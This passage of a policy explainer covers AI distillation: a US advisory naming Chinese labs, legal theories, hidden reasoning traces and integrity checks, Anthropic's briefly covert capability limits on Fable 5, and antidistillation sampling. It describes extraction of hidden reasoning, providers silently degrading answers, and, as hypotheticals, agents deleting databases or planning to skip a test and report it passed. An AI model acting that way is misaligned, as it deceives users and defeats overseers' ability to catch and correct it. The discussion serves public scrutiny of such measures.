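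Neither ministry addressed the advisory's specific claims. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, found no public rebuttal from the six companies either, as of 10 September. Stan finds the silence conspicuous because the advisory is so specific. The silence is weak evidence of guilt, though, because a company facing possible sanctions has reasons to say little whether or not the claims are true.

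### Teachers released after their student

Some of those details don't fit the models' public release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after both.

DeepSeek did update both models under the same names, so the agencies may have had later versions in mind.

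| Teacher | Release | Earliest DeepSeek version it could plausibly have helped train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324 (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later, or V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 |
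| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | 5 and 7 August 2025 | V3.1, two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match the name of any OpenAI release. They probably refer to GPT-4o mini or to the small versions of GPT-4.1.

The later versions could explain much of the list, but not Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, which all came out after mid-2025, when the agencies say this phase of distillation ended. For the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, the list can support a claim only about the older GPT models.

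Other entries have similar problems. The agencies name Gemini 3 Pro as a teacher for MiniMax's M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. A later version of M2 could explain this too. Moonshot's list of 18 models includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and "Nano Banana", a nickname for the same model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published under a licence that lets anyone build on it, so distilling it would ordinarily be authorised.

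The simplest explanation is that the agencies compiled records of which models each company had queried, then loosely matched those records to well-known Chinese models. The companies may well have distilled American models on a large scale, but readers can't treat the advisory as a precise account of which model was used to train which.

### Claims that outsiders can and cannot check

The advisory's largest claim is that distillation is the core of the six companies' development, which the agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But Bahrad Sokhansanj, a legal scholar, points out that DeepSeek is among China's strongest developers, even though it collected the least from Claude in Anthropic's February figures. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) proposes that CAISI measure how much distillation contributes before Congress passes stronger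 measures.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. In its V3 report, DeepSeek calculated that figure by pricing chip time at $2 an hour and explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was never the full cost of developing V3. The agencies do not estimate what the distilled data cost, so it is unclear whether the omission matters.

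The claim that China's government was "likely" aware is also an inference. SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* summarises their position as tacit encouragement, but not direction, from Beijing.

An intelligence agency may have good reasons to keep its sources secret, and some of its evidence probably belongs to the companies. That makes it hard to tell how many independent sources support the accusations. The advisory repeats Anthropic's finding that MiniMax quickly switched to a new Claude model and cites industry reports about networks of fraudulent accounts. If the agencies relied on the providers' logs, their advisory adds official backing to the companies' accusations but little new evidence.

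Anthropic could provide better evidence by showing an independent auditor the requests it attributes to Moonshot, along with the account and payment records. The auditor could then publish a signed finding without exposing customers' data. That would establish who asked for Fable's answers. Showing that K3 learned from them would require Moonshot's training data or tests of K3 itself. Outsiders can run such tests because Moonshot's models are open, but a resemblance to Claude would not reveal how Moonshot obtained the text. People post Claude's answers online, and a developer that collects web pages will pick some of them up.

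### Why "theft" is a disputed description

Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called Moonshot's alleged conduct "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property". Shen quotes several AI experts who replied that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Sokhansanj reviews the possible legal claims and finds that most fit distillation poorly.

Copyright could protect a model's software code, but distillation copies the model's text rather than its code, and American law grants copyright in text only where a human has contributed enough of the authorship. Patent law also offers little protection, because training on a model's answers doesn't by itself use a patented method.

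Trade secret law protects information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Anyone with an account can read a model's ordinary answers, so those answers hardly qualify. A provider could reply that someone using thousands of coordinated accounts can learn more about the model than any normal customer could. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a trade secret claim over the mass copying of insurance quotes proceed, even though each quote was public. Sokhansanj thinks the argument can go no further than that case, since it also involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code.

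Sokhansanj accepts that a claim would be stronger if distillers obtained full non-public reasoning traces, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. In September the agencies alleged this kind of extraction and said that DeepSeek had prompted models to narrate their reasoning step by step. But a model asked to explain its reasoning may write a new explanation that differs from its hidden trace, so a provider would need to show that the distiller got the trace itself.

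Contract law applies most directly, because distillers break the terms they accept when they open an account. The provider can close the account or sue for damages. But the party that accepted the terms may be a reseller or someone using a false name, and even a provider that identifies the company behind the account may struggle to enforce an American judgment in China. Sokhansanj adds that "theft" would have no clear limit if it covered every breach of terms.

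The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, may reach further. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read it as a law about barriers to access, so a customer who may use a system doesn't break the law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Distilling through a valid account is therefore probably not a crime under the Act, but getting back in after a ban might be. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public website to extract protected records. By that reasoning, the replacement accounts in the February campaigns are a more promising basis for prosecution than the training that followed.

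The choice of words has practical consequences. If the government can prove theft of trade secrets, it can seek criminal penalties under the Economic Espionage Act and impose sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. Sokhansanj fears that stretching these laws to cover distillation would eventually give AI companies control over what anyone does with their models' outputs. American start-ups and academics who distil commercial models would then face the same legal risk as Moonshot.

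### Memoranda, bills and sanctions

The April memorandum, National Science and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), sets out the administration's policy on what it calls adversarial distillation. In it, the administration alleges "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Lawfare. Kratsios said these campaigns relied on tens of thousands of accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he, like the developers, warned of cheap imitations and missing safeguards. But he also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models.

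In NSTM-4, the White House mostly promises to cooperate with American companies. According to ASIS, it planned to tell them about foreign attempts at distillation, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. The State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* describes the cable as a global warning.

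Sharing information is probably the most useful of these steps, because a distiller that spreads its requests over several providers may look ordinary to each one. But the providers are competitors, and antitrust law makes them cautious about cooperating. Sokhansanj proposes a narrow exemption that would let them exchange information about fraudulent accounts. SecureWorld notes that the September advisory calls for this cooperation but doesn't specify who would organise it or what legal protection the companies would have.

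Congress has considered harsher measures. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would define the offence, establish a list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in April 2026, but in July Sokhansanj still described its sanctions power as a proposal.

The definition matters more than the list, because a definition that covers any training on a closed model's outputs against the provider's wishes would make a breach of contract grounds for sanctions. A definition limited to using false identities and evading bans would stay closer to conduct that existing law may already punish. To impose sanctions, the government must also decide which companies distilled which models, and the errors in the advisory are a reason to let accused companies see and contest the evidence. Sokhansanj expects sanctions to work better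 as punishment or as a tool of foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation.

A bill from October 2026 concerns guidance from NIST. Such guidance could spread good methods for detecting distillation, but it would normally be voluntary.

### Delays at Chinese companies

The providers' safeguards may have had more effect so far than the government's threats. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so by 26 November. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters about the delay, and one said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026).

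This claim comes from a single anonymous source with knowledge of the company's plans, and "partly" could mean a little or a lot. Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters. If better safeguards delayed GLM-5.5, Z.AI had been counting on answers from American models, which would support the agencies' claim that it distilled them. The delay would also suggest that those answers were hard to replace quickly. The delay was short when Reuters reported it, and on 23 November Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models with three or four times as many parameters.

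American chip restrictions are a separate cause of delay. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences meant to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The rule came too late to explain why Z.AI had already fallen behind. But Z.AI had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of the year, and the same source said the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. That forecast is about chips, so it is not evidence that safeguards have slowed Moonshot.

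Distillers can also switch to a different teacher model. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) describes reports that the two companies trained newer models on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. If those reports are right, Anthropic's safeguards protected Claude partly by driving the distillers to a competitor's model, and a provider acting alone can do little to prevent that.

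## Withholding a model's reasoning from its users

Distillers value reasoning traces above most other outputs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users only a summary of these traces, or nothing. This makes the models harder to copy, but it also prevents a company whose AI agent has rewritten its files from reading the agent's full reasoning for doing so.

### What a student learns from the reasoning

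In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It divides 1071 by 462, which leaves a remainder of 147, then divides 462 by 147, which leaves 21. Finally, it divides 147 by 21, which leaves no remainder, so the answer is 21. These steps show a student model a method that works for any pair of numbers, which the answer alone does not.

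Claude's visible answer to this question also explains the method, so hiding the trace would protect little. On harder problems, the trace contains much that the answer omits, because Claude tries several approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons whatever fails. A finished proof normally leaves out the failed attempts, which give a student model examples of noticing a mistake and recovering from it.

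*CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) measured how much an account of the teacher's reasoning adds. The first teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, worked through multi-step tasks. Some students trained only on the teacher's actions, with the reasoning left blank. To preserve these students' own way of reasoning, the training penalised them for drifting from their original behaviour on text they had written themselves. Other training data added short summaries of the teacher's reasoning. The test was AppWorld, in which an agent must complete everyday tasks in simulated apps.

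| Student | Teacher | Training data | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions | 7% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions and summaries | 7% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.6 Luna | Visible outputs and OpenAI's summaries | 7% | 48% |

The summaries raised the small student's gain from 11 to 28 percentage points. With them, the small student also beat a student eight times its size that had trained on actions alone.

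The last row matters most to providers because GPT-5.6 Luna is a closed model. Kopiczko and colleagues used only its visible outputs and the reasoning summaries that OpenAI's API returns. The student's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, also rose from 3% to 28%. A provider that hides the full trace but publishes a summary still supplies useful training data.

Full traces seem to be even more useful than summaries. OpenAI compared the two in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). According to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), students trained on exact traces outperformed students trained on summaries in coding and defensive security work. O'Shei doesn't give the scores, which would show how much a provider gains by replacing traces with summaries.

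Some reasoning also stays visible when the provider withholds the reasoning trace. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distillers ask models to criticise a solution or explain a grade, which leads the model to put its reasoning in the answer. Teachers and programmers routinely make the same requests for legitimate reasons.

### From o1 to empty blocks

OpenAI set the pattern in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Users saw a model-written summary instead of the full chain of thought. In its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring as reasons for hiding the full version. It hoped to read the hidden reasoning for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. This monitoring works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the reasoning to follow its content policies. It also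 did not want to show users reasoning without that training.

Other developers were more open at first. DeepSeek showed R1's full reasoning in January 2025, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking a month later. With the Claude 4 models, Anthropic switched to returning summaries and encrypted the full thinking (AWS, *Differences in thinking across model versions*, 2026). Google also introduced summaries for Gemini in May 2025, and said their clearer structure would make the model's work easier to understand and debug.

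Up to Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's API returned a summary of the model's reasoning by default. From Opus 4.7 on, it returns an empty block unless the programmer asks for the summary. No setting returns the raw text. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse and that the main benefit of empty blocks is that the answer starts to appear sooner.

The companies' reasons have changed over time and differ between features. Distillation is now a prominent one, and OpenAI and Anthropic present it as a danger to the public as well as a commercial loss. OpenAI's November post has a section on protecting exact traces for cybersecurity. A company that only wanted to help its users read the reasoning could offer the summary alongside the original.

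Researchers have found that hidden reasoning is not perfectly protected. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that an attempt to extract it had begun by early July 2026.

### Preserved thinking

Anthropic's largest recent change concerns what customers may do with reasoning they can't read. With each new message in an API conversation with Claude, the customer's software normally resends the system prompt (standing instructions from the software's developer), the list of tools Claude may use, the earlier messages and the "thinking blocks" that contain Claude's reasoning. Each block has a signature field that holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Anthropic's server decrypts this copy and gives it to Claude, which can then continue from where its reasoning left off.

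Customers used to be able to edit the conversation around a reasoning block. According to Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it, and returns an error if anything has changed. Customers can instead have the API remove the affected blocks, in which case Claude answers without that reasoning.

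The rule hinders distillation because Claude never receives its old reasoning in an edited conversation, and so can't print that reasoning. Previously, an edited conversation could lead Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. Anthropic calls such edits a common technique in distillation campaigns.

The check rejects harmless edits as well as a distiller's. Suppose a shop's assistant includes the current time in its system prompt. A customer asks about a late parcel at 10:00, and Claude reasons about the order and replies. When the customer asks a second question at 10:05, the shop's software rebuilds the system prompt with the new time and sends the conversation back. The changed digit invalidates every earlier thinking block, so the customer gets an error instead of an answer. LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to many companies' models, warns its users about this kind of rebuilding.

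Anthropic introduced the check on 1 September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). At first it applied only to accounts created on or after 31 August, because Anthropic saw most distillation-related abuse on new accounts. By early October the same rule applied to Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which enforce the check for every account.

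Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a technical page with the same title as the support article, explains that each model can read only certain other models' blocks. A conversation that moves from Fable 5.1 to the less capable Opus 5.5, for instance, loses Fable's reasoning while it stays on Opus. On four of the newest models, a block also works only in the account that created it or a linked one, so a distiller who loses an account can't carry its blocks to the next.

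Several legitimate practices depend on editing a conversation, and Anthropic offers a replacement for most of them.

| What the software did | What it must do now |
|---|---|
| Replaced old messages with a summary so that a long conversation would fit | Let Anthropic's API write the summary |
| Added or removed tools during a session | Append the change to the conversation |
| Inserted a reminder for one turn and then deleted it | Send a system message that expires after the turn |
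| Deleted a password or personal data from the history | Delete every later thinking block as well |

Anthropic expects the first of these, compaction, to be the most common problem. On 14 September, two weeks after the check began, it released a version of compaction that can keep recent reasoning valid. Removing the blocks avoids the error, but Anthropic warns that this can make Claude write significantly more, which customers pay for. Anthropic's own products, such as its programming agent Claude Code, handle the blocks automatically. Developers of competing tools built on the API must handle the blocks themselves, which gives Anthropic a modest commercial advantage.

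Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods together cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. But Anthropic can count only the distillation it recognises, so the estimate may omit campaigns that escape detection.

OpenAI adopted a similar rule. O'Shei reports that its API drops the later reasoning when someone edits an earlier message. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The tests covered attacks OpenAI knew about, but the size of the drop suggests that hiding reasoning can be made much more reliable. Unlike altering answers to suspected distillers, this method also mostly preserves answer quality, as long as the customer's software follows the rules.

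### A signature only the provider can check

A signed thinking block is a small attestation that Claude wrote the reasoning and, on models with preserved thinking, that it did so in this conversation. Anthropic's server checks this claim whenever it receives a block back.

In the earlier example of the testing firm Alder, anyone could check the signature with Alder's public key. Anthropic keeps the key to its thinking blocks, so customers can't read or verify them. The signature protects Anthropic against a customer who invents reasoning and passes it off as Claude's.

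The encrypted reasoning blocks also benefit customers, though less directly. They let Claude keep its line of thought across a long task, and they prevent someone who finds a leaked transcript from reading any private information in the reasoning. But they don't help a customer prove anything to a third party. If an agent deletes a company's database, the company's logs may contain a complete record of the agent's reasoning that only Anthropic can open. Even to show an insurer which model gave an answer, the company would need a signature that outsiders can check.

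### What users and researchers lose

In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, the blogger patrick (2026) describes opening Claude Code's session logs to inspect the agent's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text. patrick warns developers to consider this before they promise anyone an audit trail, because they can record what an agent received and did, but not the reasoning that led to its actions.

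O'Shei argues that hiding a model's reasoning from its users is a safety problem. The reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders, and someone who reads it in time may be able to stop a destructive action. O'Shei concedes that the reasoning isn't always reliable, since it may not match what the model goes on to do. But an unreliable warning can still be useful, particularly when users would otherwise discover the problem only after the damage was done.

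Summaries recover some of what users lose when they can't see a model's reasoning. A good summary will often show whether an agent misread an instruction, for example. But Anthropic has a different model write the summary, and that model may leave out a brief remark that would have alarmed a careful reader, such as a plan to skip a test and report that it passed.

This seriously limits outside researchers. Someone studying how often Claude considers deceiving a user can't tell whether a summary lacks such thoughts because Claude never had them or because the summariser dropped them. Researchers can read the full traces of open models such as R1, but the results may not hold for the closed models that most people use. OpenAI argued in 2024 that unedited reasoning is valuable for catching misbehaviour. If so, withholding it leaves the developer as the main judge of its own model.

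Asking Claude to explain itself only partly makes up for the hidden reasoning. On several recent models, a request for its internal reasoning may bring a refusal, which Anthropic labels "reasoning_extraction". Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for these refusals even when they arrive before any output, including when an honest customer triggers one, on the grounds that it measures few false positives in this category.

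Customers also pay for the hidden reasoning. Anthropic bills every reasoning token as output, whether it returns a summary or an empty block. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens. If it reasons for 10,000 tokens and writes a 500-token answer, the output costs 42 cents, including 40 cents for reasoning the customer can't read. If the customer's software sends the reasoning back on later turns, Anthropic bills it again as input, at a lower rate.

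Charging for hidden reasoning is reasonable, because the reasoning takes computing power and improves the answer. But customers can't check the bill, because it includes tokens they never see. They can't tell whether the model spent 10,000 tokens on a difficult step or on repeating itself.

### Trade secrets and information of public interest

The case for secrecy about traces doesn't extend to most of what the public needs to know about AI models. Toner made this argument to the Senate by comparing two lists. The trade secrets are model weights, training methods, training datasets and chip designs. The information of public interest includes

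- results of tests for capabilities and risks;
- the goals a developer trains its models to pursue;
- the developer's reasons for thinking its precautions are sufficient;
- how far AI has taken over the developer's own research;
- reports from whistleblowers.

The two lists barely overlap, so a developer could publish how often its model tried to deceive testers, and describe the tests, without releasing any reasoning traces. Concern about distillation is therefore a poor excuse for withholding safety results, and Toner warned the committee against accepting intellectual property as a reason for doing so.

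Toner doesn't discuss reasoning traces, which are harder to classify. A distiller needs them in bulk, and a million traces are a training dataset, which belongs with the trade secrets. A customer or investigator usually needs only a few, as evidence about an accident such as an agent deleting a database.

Verifying who the customer is would work better than giving each account a small allowance of full reasoning, which fails because distillers spread their requests over thousands of accounts. In June, patrick understood Anthropic's documentation to offer full reasoning under an enterprise agreement. This is a version of customer verification, but it leaves out individuals and most researchers.

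Toner also describes a form of disclosure that would suit researchers, in which an independent auditor works inside the company's facilities under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could read thousands of raw traces and publish how often the model planned to mislead someone. Anthropic could also decrypt the relevant blocks on request for a customer investigating an accident.

The customer would still have to trust that the decrypted text was the original. To let the customer check, a provider could hash the full trace together with a random number and send the hash with each answer. The hash would be useless as training data. If the provider later released the trace and the random number, the customer could hash them again and see whether anyone had changed the text.

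## Claude Fable 5 and answers made worse without notice

Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't make its answers worse, but a provider can also weaken the answers. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Fable 5 would give some users weakened answers without notice.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card, which reports the model's test results and safeguards. The card originally said that Anthropic would limit Fable's effectiveness on requests for help with "frontier LLM development", the building of the most advanced large language models. Fable would still answer these requests, but the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since replaced this passage, but Willison (2026) quotes it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The original passage lists three possible methods: changing the user's prompt before Fable reads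 it, adding "steering vectors" that shift the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning a small number of its weights.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average number of requests, about three in ten of their answers would be weaker. The real share was probably lower, because companies that train large models tend to be heavy users.

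Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, then at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologised the next day and revised the system card on 11 June.

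Under the revised policy, Anthropic's apps send a flagged request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, though developers can choose to have Opus answer automatically.

### Frontier development and distillation

Anthropic's original system card contradicts some accounts that described the hidden safeguard as a defence against distillation. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic makes Claude Fable guardrails visible after apology* (2026), for example, reports that Anthropic had silently altered responses to suspected distillation requests and would now send those requests to Opus 4.8. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that the new safeguards would be invisible "unlike" its measures for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the launch announcement,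 in which Anthropic also promised to tell users whenever a suspected distillation request went to Opus.

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) still lists distillation attempts and frontier AI development as separate triggers. Its examples of frontier development are building pretraining pipelines and infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. A company that asks Fable to repair its training software wants help with its own engineering, and it may never train a model on the reply. A distiller might ask a hundred thousand mathematics questions without mentioning AI development.

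Both measures are meant to make it harder for competitors to benefit from Claude. Anthropic said its concern about frontier development was that Fable might speed up other developers whose models posed similar risks but had weaker safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary on the system card, accepts that Anthropic may refuse to help competitors build frontier models, but calls the original policy a serious mistake.

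### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

In a statement quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explained why it had made the safeguard invisible. A visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time, because people can probe it by changing a request until it gets through. An invisible one can be narrower, and Anthropic said this let it release Fable quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake). It dropped the approach because users "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why".

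The argument about probing has some technical support. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites an automated attack published by the UK's AI Security Institute. The attack improves a prompt step by step, based on whether the safeguard flags each version. An attacker who receives a slightly worse answer instead of a notice gets a much less useful signal. The essay also asks why, if silent safeguards work better, Anthropic didn't use them against cyberattacks, which seem more dangerous. Anthropic's explanation suggests that the main advantage was a faster release.

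Anthropic warned that making the safeguards visible might mean more false positives while it refined the new classifiers, the programs that flag requests. One commenter on the essay was checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper when the work passed from Fable to Opus 4.8. The commenter said Opus did the job well enough that they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

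Weakening a model in a controlled way is also difficult. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard made Claude's reasoning fail repeatedly, with signs of distress. The released version did not increase those signs.

### The advice to alter answers

Three months after Anthropic's apology, the NSA, CISA and FBI urged American AI companies in their September advisory to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make their campaigns less useful. SecureWorld describes the proposed changes as shallower reasoning, different but correct lines of reasoning, and variations in style. CyberInsider adds that providers could send suspicious requests to less capable models, and that the agencies would reserve such measures for "high-confidence" cases.

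The provider would not notify the account holder, because a distiller who learned of the change could move to another account. Anthropic had given the same reason for its invisible safeguard.

These changes would have very different effects on an honest user. A proof that takes another correct route is still good, but shallower reasoning may produce a wrong one. With Fable, Anthropic now does send the request to a weaker model, but it tells the user.

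Secrecy is also less effective against distillers than against ordinary customers. According to the agencies, distillers already check answers for tampering. A company with thousands of accounts can send the same question through several of them and compare the replies, which a customer with one account can't do.

### How antidistillation sampling works

Antidistillation sampling (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, *Antidistillation Sampling*, 2025) is the best-known published method for making a model's text less useful to a distiller. It aims to make a student trained on the text do worse at a chosen task than it would with ordinary text, while keeping the text likely under the teacher's normal probabilities so that the teacher stays useful.

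The provider doesn't know which student the distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. Let $\theta_P$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell(\theta_P)$ its loss on the chosen task, such as solving mathematics problems. If the proxy trains on a token $x$, its weights move in the direction that makes $x$ more likely. For a small training step, the effect on the loss is proportional to

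$$\Delta(x) = \big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\ \nabla \log p(x;\theta_P) \big\rangle$$

The probability $p$ depends on the text so far, which the formula leaves out. A positive $\Delta(x)$ means training on $x$ would make the proxy worse at the task, so $\Delta$ is a harm score.

Calculating this separately for every token in a vocabulary would be far too slow. But the same product also gives the rate at which the probability of $x$ changes when the proxy's weights move in the direction that increases its loss. The provider can therefore estimate every harm score at once:

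$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(x;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}, \qquad g = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)$$

In practice, the provider

1. computes $g$ once, before it answers any requests;
2. makes a copy of the proxy and moves its weights a tiny distance $\epsilon$ along $g$, which makes the copy slightly worse at the task;
3. runs the proxy and the copy at each step of an answer, and gives a high harm score to tokens that the damaged copy prefers more than the original does;
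4. adds the harm scores to the teacher's log probabilities and picks the next token from the result:

$$x \sim \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(\frac{\log p(x;\theta_T)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\right)$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the teacher's weights, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The provider chooses $\lambda$, which sets how strongly the harm scores count.

In the earlier example, the teacher completes "The dog chased the" at a temperature of 1. Suppose the three words have the harm scores below.

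| Next word | Harm score | Ordinary probability (λ = 0) | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | −0.5 | 88% | 49% | under 0.1% |
| squirrel | 1.5 | 12% | 49% | 27% |
| theorem | 2 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 73% |

At $\lambda = 1$, the teacher writes "squirrel" much more often, a change a reader would hardly notice. At $\lambda = 10$, it usually writes that the dog chased the theorem.

Savani and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. The proxy came from a different model family than the student, so the test also showed that the provider doesn't need to guess the student's design. For comparison, they damaged the teacher's text by raising the teacher's sampling temperature. To push the student below its accuracy before distillation, they had to raise the temperature until the teacher itself got only 20% of problems right. With antidistillation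 sampling, the teacher still got 70% right.

That is a much better tradeoff, but 70% is still a serious drop from the 82% the teacher reached at a milder setting. The text also gets worse. In a sample from a setting with 70.8% accuracy, the teacher had to calculate a painter's sales. Its reasoning repeated the word "fiber" and included a claim that its main role was to provide XML-RPC requests, a kind of message between programs. The teacher then worked out the correct answer, $1,200.

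This would pass a benchmark that checks only the final answer, but it fails users who read the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer. Providers that already hide the full reasoning would have to alter the summaries or the answers, which customers rely on.

### Cleaner text and students that keep learning

Later researchers have tried to make the changes harder to notice. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats the problem as a game in which the distiller may notice altered text, and its method changes only a few influential parts of the reasoning. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling can leave the final answer correct while the reasoning becomes incoherent or mixes languages. It argues that researchers should measure whether the reasoning is fluent and usable, as well as the teacher's accuracy. It also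 proposes a method that produces cleaner text.

Cleaner text would help honest users, but they would find it harder to tell that it had been altered. It would still be unclear whether the damage to the student model lasts.

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested how long the harm to a student model lasts. Earlier studies had measured students immediately after distillation, but a company that wants a strong model will normally continue with reinforcement learning. The researchers used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to its normal level. All three harmed the student at first. After reinforcement learning, the students of the two less damaged teachers performed almost as well as one that had learned from unaltered text. They also did better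 than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the altered text had still helped them.

The strongest setting did lasting damage, but mainly because it made the teacher so bad. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial provider. They tested only small models on mathematics problems, so the result may not hold for frontier models or long programming tasks. But the result fits Beren's view that another model's text mostly gives a student a head start, which somewhat worse text can still provide.

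They also argue that a provider can't withhold useful information from distillers alone. A mathematician and a distiller may both ask for a proof, and leaving out steps harms both. They think it makes more sense to restrict a single dangerous subject, and cite a report that Fable's cybersecurity safeguards stopped a competitor's attempt to distil its hacking skills. Those safeguards were visible, so a provider can sometimes stop a distiller without deceiving anyone.

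For other subjects, they recommend looking for patterns across many related requests. Even then, the provider has to decide which accounts are suspicious, and it will sometimes be wrong.

### How many innocent users receive worse answers

Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers. The number of innocent users who receive altered answers depends on how many distillers the provider's detector catches and how often it flags honest accounts.

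| Distillers caught | Honest accounts flagged | Distillers affected | Innocent users affected | Innocent users per distiller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 11 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 500 | 100 | 0.2 |

Honest accounts outnumber distillers' accounts 999 to 1, so a detector that is right about 99% of honest accounts would still give worse answers to 11 innocent users for every distiller. In the last row, the provider acts only when it is very confident, as the agencies advise. It then gives worse answers to one innocent user for every five distillers, but half the distillers still get good answers.

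These rates are assumptions, and no provider has published its own in enough detail to replace them. Anthropic's 0.03% can't replace them either, because it covers every request the hidden safeguard would have affected, including those it correctly identified, and because it concerned frontier development rather than distillation.

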